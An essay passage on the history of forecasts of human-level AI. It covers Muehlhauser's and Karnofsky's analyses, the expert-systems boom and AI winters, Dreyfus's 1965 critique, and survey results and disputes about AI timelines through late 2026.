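The collectors' connections may have shaped which other forecasts they found. MIRI created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the 1990s group. Muehlhauser thinks that searchers with contacts in machine learning, for example, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He therefore declines to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the data. The same caution should apply to patterns that favour his own account, including the six short forecasts from before 1980.

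### Forecasts of human-level AI after 1973

Hype about human-level AI, commercial hype about narrower products, and funding did not always rise and fall together, though accounts of AI's booms and busts can treat them as one trend.

According to Muehlhauser, the histories he read all seem to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard HLMI would be to achieve. Daniel Crevier writes that the techniques of the 1960s worked only on carefully simplified problems, and that older researchers gradually realised their schedule had been far too fast. Nilsson recalls that the field turned from general problem solvers to specialised programs during the 1970s, partly because the general problem was "very hard".

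The change was probably less uniform than this suggests. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at the MIT laboratory when he visited in 1974, and said the problems began to look harder only a few years later. In Michie's survey, more than a quarter of respondents still expected human-level systems by 1992.

Muehlhauser's most specific evidence is that the MIRI dataset contains only three individual forecasts of HLMI published between 1971 and 1992. Hans Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. Both men extrapolated trends in computing power to predict when machines would match their estimates of the human brain's power. Their reasoning had little to do with the commercial products of the day.

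Three is surely an undercount, since Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the dataset lacks. But if optimists are more likely than pessimists to publish a date, as he suspects was true in the early years, a long period with few published dates probably had few confident optimists.

Muehlhauser knows of no surveys of AI researchers' expectations conducted between 1972 and 2005. A survey from the AI boom of the 1980s would be better evidence.

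### The expert-systems boom

That boom began when expert systems started to make money. The first commercial success, a program called R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers. Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, estimates that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

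Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about such products. Crevier remembered it that way, writing that broad AI might still have been many years off but that programs capturing an expert's decisions in a narrow field suddenly seemed close.

The press sometimes went further. A writer for *Fortune* opened a 1982 article by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough. Muehlhauser dismisses the opening as a hook, because the rest of the article describes how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer reported that Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, saw the new systems as largely 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

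Japan's Fifth Generation project is harder to reconcile with Muehlhauser's interpretation. The Japanese government announced it in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers", and the United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own. Muehlhauser mentions the project but does not examine what its planners promised. If they meant something close to HLMI, at least one very prominent forecast of it in the 1980s was over-optimistic.

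Senior researchers tried to restrain the enthusiasm at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom, where they introduced the term "AI winter" as a warning. The moderator, Drew McDermott, said that people who had been in the field for more than about four years were deeply uneasy and feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He urged his colleagues to prevent this "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

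The panel is good evidence that the failure of the 1960s forecasts had made experienced researchers more careful. It also confirms that expectations were high elsewhere, and McDermott's call for discipline implies that the field was partly to blame.

### Funding and the AI winters

Historians disagree about whether there had already been an AI winter in the 1970s. Some of Muehlhauser's sources date one from about 1973, when DARPA reduced its support for AI and Lighthill's report led the British government to withdraw AI funding from all but two universities. Russell and Norvig date the setbacks from 1966, when the US government stopped funding machine translation. Nilsson calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" and thinks the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

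Thomas Haigh argues in his 2023 column in Communications of the ACM that the field as a whole never shrank. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main US society for computer scientists. SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, a period that people usually describe as the worst of the first winter. From 1969 to 1978, it grew about sixfold while the association grew by less than half. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

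Membership measures interest, so it can rise while research funding falls. Haigh accepts that a few elite laboratories may have suffered. A 1973 law barred ARPA, DARPA's predecessor, from funding research without a direct military use, and MIT and Stanford had depended heavily on its grants. Haigh suggests that people from these laboratories shaped how the field remembers the decade, because they gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

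The cuts had causes besides disappointment with AI. The American law came out of concern about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War. In Britain, the research council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify ending support for Michie's laboratory. A funding cut is therefore a poor measure of how far researchers had over-promised. Haigh finds it unclear whether Lighthill's report had much effect abroad, and neither Haigh nor Muehlhauser assembled the spending figures that would show how large the cuts were overall.

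Haigh still doesn't excuse the founders, whose over-estimates he considers severe. He points out that people in the same era also made over-optimistic predictions about computer graphics and databases, but that those fields eventually met and surpassed them. The early AI researchers' methods never delivered what Simon had promised.

Haigh calls the slump of the late 1980s the real AI winter. It followed the collapse of a bubble in expert systems, so it is a good reason to be wary of commercial promises about AI. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of HLMI, because researchers seem to have published few of them during the boom.

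Haigh argues that early AI had few products to sell, so it depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. The MIT researcher Patrick Winston told *Fortune* much the same in 1982, recalling that when money was scarce the field had been locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration". Researchers may have learned from the founders' mistakes, but the incentive to exaggerate can return whenever they compete for money.

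## Early critics, and how far to discount forecasts today

A funder in the 1960s could have read published criticism of AI's early optimists. Muehlhauser asked whether that criticism would have persuaded the funder to reject Simon and Minsky's hopes for AI.

Muehlhauser thinks he would have had less reason to distrust experts then than he has now. Long-range forecasting was at its most prestigious, and the US government paid research institutes such as RAND large sums for it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had not yet published his studies of how poorly experts predict.

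### Taube and Pierce in 1961

The librarian Mortimer Taube's 1961 book was one of the earliest critiques of AI. Muehlhauser doubts it would have persuaded him. Taube argued that machine intelligence is incompatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of mechanical rules covering basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. But human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, and Taube never explained why a machine could not also be intelligent without violating it.

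Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, because the elements of two languages don't match one to one. He gave little reason to think that computers couldn't have something like intuition. In his fourth chapter, he seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play checkers. Muehlhauser stopped reading there, so his verdict covers only part of the book.

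John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was a more impressive doubter, though he said he was no expert on computers. He described the limits of existing programs at the 1961 panel discussion where Shannon also urged caution. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the computers of the day. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points in detail.

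Minsky then said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He was more willing to bet that the 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

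The exchange is good evidence that an intelligent outsider could hear the optimists make their case and remain unconvinced. It is weaker evidence that such a person could have forecast well. Pierce said he did not know what would happen, and someone who declines to predict will be unconvinced even by a sound forecast.

### Dreyfus's argument

According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate the AI research of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found a recurring pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty:

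- **Games.** Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice, and it had not improved since.
- **Problem solving.** A program proved simple theorems in geometry in 1959. Its author wrote the next year that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not.
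- **Translation.** Mechanical dictionaries worked early on. Government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good automatic translation.
- **Pattern recognition.** In 1959 the best estimates gave five years for a reliable machine that could read varied print. In 1963 a leading researcher saw no such machine coming in the foreseeable future.

Dreyfus traced these difficulties to three things that people do and programs did not. One was using information at the edge of awareness. Simon had recorded a chess player who began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the piece by checking possibilities one by one, since players seem to consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. The look of the whole board drew the player's attention to the piece before the player started working through moves, whereas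 a program had to work through moves from the start.

People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned logic proofs by ignoring minor rules, but they had decided themselves that eight of the twelve rules were essential and four were not. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that required insight. If another program did the sorting, it would need its own way to tell what mattered, and so on without end.

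The third ability is to tolerate ambiguity. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in machine translation. When a story about a child looking for a toy box says "the box was in the pen", readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer all the facts of this kind that people know. Dreyfus added that people make a meaning only as precise as they need it to be. For example, "Stand near me" means a different distance to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at a test site.

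AI researchers could reply that the mind does all this through rapid unconscious steps, much like a program. Dreyfus answered that they had assumed this without showing it. When Newell and Simon compared their program's steps with those of a person solving the same problem, they found five discrepancies, yet presented the program as a general framework for understanding such behaviour. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. But he thought this was impossible in practice and would not show that people think in discrete steps.

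He then sorted intelligent activities by how far digital computers could go with them:

| Kind of activity | Examples | What Dreyfus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Simple formal | Checkers, easily computed proofs, reading a typed page | Success |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Limited progress |
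| Non-formal | Understanding language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Failure without a different kind of machine |

He thought researchers had succeeded with the simple activities and wrongly assumed that more of the same work would lead to the others. He compared them to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon.

### How well the critique has aged

Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus, "a continental philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger". The histories he had read disagreed about Dreyfus, and he suspected that the hostile ones were right. But after reading Dreyfus's 1965 text, he judged its criticisms largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He didn't have time to explain why in detail.

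Dreyfus was right on the point that mattered most for a forecaster. He said that hand-written rules and guided search, which had worked for checkers and logic, would not work for language and perception, and in the following decades they did not. Anyone who accepted this in 1965 would have given Simon's twenty-year forecast little chance.

But Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. Karnofsky (2016) reports in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the best error rate in a major image-recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. The winning systems used deep learning, in which a large artificial neural network learns from examples. They ran on digital computers and did a task in the category Dreyfus had called intractable.

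Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus on the grounds that he used words loosely and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. That is a fair reading of many passages, but not all. Dreyfus also wrote that machines for non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers", and he called for research on a different kind of hardware.

Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky at MIT, made a related criticism in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and hostile reply. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. Deep learning has borne out that objection, because programmers never had to write down the rules that Dreyfus thought nobody could state. But the objection did not show that Simon's methods would work within twenty years.

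### Fifteen hours or forty

Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have shared the early enthusiasm if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists. If he had spent more than 40 hours seriously trying to estimate the pace of progress, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's. He is more confident of this for the years after 1965, when he would have had a good chance of finding Dreyfus's report.

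Muehlhauser admits that hindsight makes these guesses uncertain. He might not have understood Dreyfus's report at the time, or he might have found it convincing but deferred to the experts who rejected it. He might also never have opened it because of who wrote it. This last possibility is quite likely, because he had known about the dispute over Dreyfus for several years before he read the report in 2016.

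In the extra hours, a conscientious analyst would also have read Newell and Simon, who, as Brey notes, vigorously criticised Dreyfus's report. Muehlhauser thinks that AI researchers seldom answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did, and that anyone who checked the original could have seen this. He may be right, but this assumes that the analyst would have had the patience to check.

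Muehlhauser asks whether the founders' optimism would have led him to give even their grandest predictions, say, a 10% chance of being right, and he doesn't settle the question. An analyst could have agreed with Pierce about what was likely and still have given those predictions a 10% chance. In 2016, a probability of that size was enough for Open Philanthropy to make AI risk a priority, so even 40 hours of study might not have changed a funder's decision in 1965.

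### What Karnofsky concluded

Karnofsky used Muehlhauser's findings within weeks, in his announcement of 16 May 2016. He concluded that researchers had overestimated the pace of AI in at least one past period, but saw "little evidence of similar dynamics after that period". He thought one should discount researchers' claims somewhat because people tend to be too enthusiastic about their own field, but that the history of forecasts gave little additional reason to do so.

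He was less confident than Muehlhauser that study would have helped. He thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the early forecasts, and added that those forecasts may have been rational even though they turned out wrong.

This conclusion helped Karnofsky defend his central estimate of at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. He called that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He based the 10% estimate mainly on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers had been listing the core problems that AI still had to solve, and the group's views pointed to a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky gave less weight to surveys and to trends in computing power, though he found them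 consistent with the estimate.

The estimate therefore depended on the judgement of AI researchers, who were also Karnofsky's close friends. If their judgement deserved a heavy discount, the estimate would have lost much of its support. Karnofsky did not say how large either discount should be. The size matters because his ranking of the cause depended partly on the 10% probability, which would fall to 5% if halved.

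### How much one failure should count

Laplace's rule of succession illustrates why it matters whether we count one past failure or several, though neither Muehlhauser nor Karnofsky used it. The rule applies to someone who starts with no idea how often something fails. After *n* trials with *s* failures, the estimated chance that the next trial fails is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here a trial is a period of AI forecasting, and it fails if the forecasts prove far too optimistic.

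| Record | Estimated chance that current forecasts are far too optimistic |
|---|---|
| No past periods | 1/2 (50%) |
| One failure | 2/3 (67%) |
| Three failures | 4/5 (80%) |
| One failure and one success | 2/4 (50%) |

Someone who thought there had been three failures and learned there had been only one should become more trusting, but only by 13 percentage points. The first failure alone lowers trust by 17 points, so it isn't negligible for someone with no other information.

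Karnofsky did have other information, since he already expected researchers to be over-enthusiastic. If that expectation was worth as much as seeing 12 earlier periods, 8 of them failures, he would start by putting the chance of failure at 67% (8/12). One more failure would raise that to 69% (9/13), and three more to 73% (11/15). On these assumptions, he was right that the history adds little, but it would have added little even if the standard story were true.

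The formula treats each period as a separate test of whether AI researchers are too optimistic, but the founders were a small group who influenced one another, and the methods and the people have changed since. One episode is weak evidence that AI researchers are always too optimistic or that they no longer are.

The table's last row also shows that the estimate depends on how one counts the decades after 1973. Karnofsky described researchers since the 1970s as "fairly circumspect". That may be true, but few forecasts from this period can be checked, because few were dated and many had target dates that had not yet passed in 2016. It is safer to treat those decades as missing data than as a success, which leaves the estimate at 67%.

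Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a priority when it published both documents, so a finding that past forecasts justified heavily discounting current ones would have been inconvenient. Karnofsky's estimate is also hard to check because, as he acknowledged, it relied on many undocumented conversations.

### Forecasts since 2016

Muehlhauser later looked for better evidence on whether people can forecast ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was hard to learn much from old forecasts, even after commissioning a new study of them. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could be true or false depending on what counts as a high IQ. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were made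 with 50% confidence but a bad one if they were made with 90% confidence.

Most early forecasts of human-level AI have both faults. They clearly predicted it too early, but it's unclear how badly calibrated the forecasters were.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is easier to score because it asked for probabilities. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's 32 narrow milestones after six and a half years. The median answers implied that about 9 would have happened by then, and he judged that 10 had. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

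The researchers scored 0.19. Their score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times later or sooner, so they had no large bias in either direction. But they were only modestly good at telling which milestones would happen. Someone who knew in advance that 10 of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, and gave each a 31% chance would have scored 0.21.

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Most of the errors found since then are forecasts whose dates were too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates from the 2016 survey, including 2051 for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and 2066 for proving theorems as hard as those in top journals. OpenAI's models reached the theorem-proving level about forty years early.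 In October 2026 they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Extrapolating a trend would also have given too late a date. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, counted as the time a skilled human would need. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of this measure at roughly seven months. Starting from about an hour in March 2025, that rate gives about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

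Researchers have brought their forecasts of human-level AI forward too. Their median date was 2056 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey. These surveys defined human-level AI as machines that outperform people at every task, which is a stricter definition than Muehlhauser's HLMI. The median date for the full automation of labour also fell, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 one.

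A change of mind doesn't show that the earlier date was wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that rewording a question can move answers by ten to fifteen years, as much as the drop itself. They think the shift towards earlier dates is real because it also appears in prediction markets and models based on computing power. But they warn that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved so far to tell whose probabilities to trust.

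### The dispute in late 2026

Well-informed people still disagree widely. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he had recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

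The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

History gives some support to each of them. Patel expects success in mathematics to spread to every other field. Dreyfus's report describes researchers in the 1960s who made a similar leap from logic and checkers and were wrong. But the programs of the 1960s failed at language and perception, which current systems handle well. Moving the 2016 survey's dates for writing, coding and mathematics later, to correct for the founders' optimism, would have made those forecasts worse.
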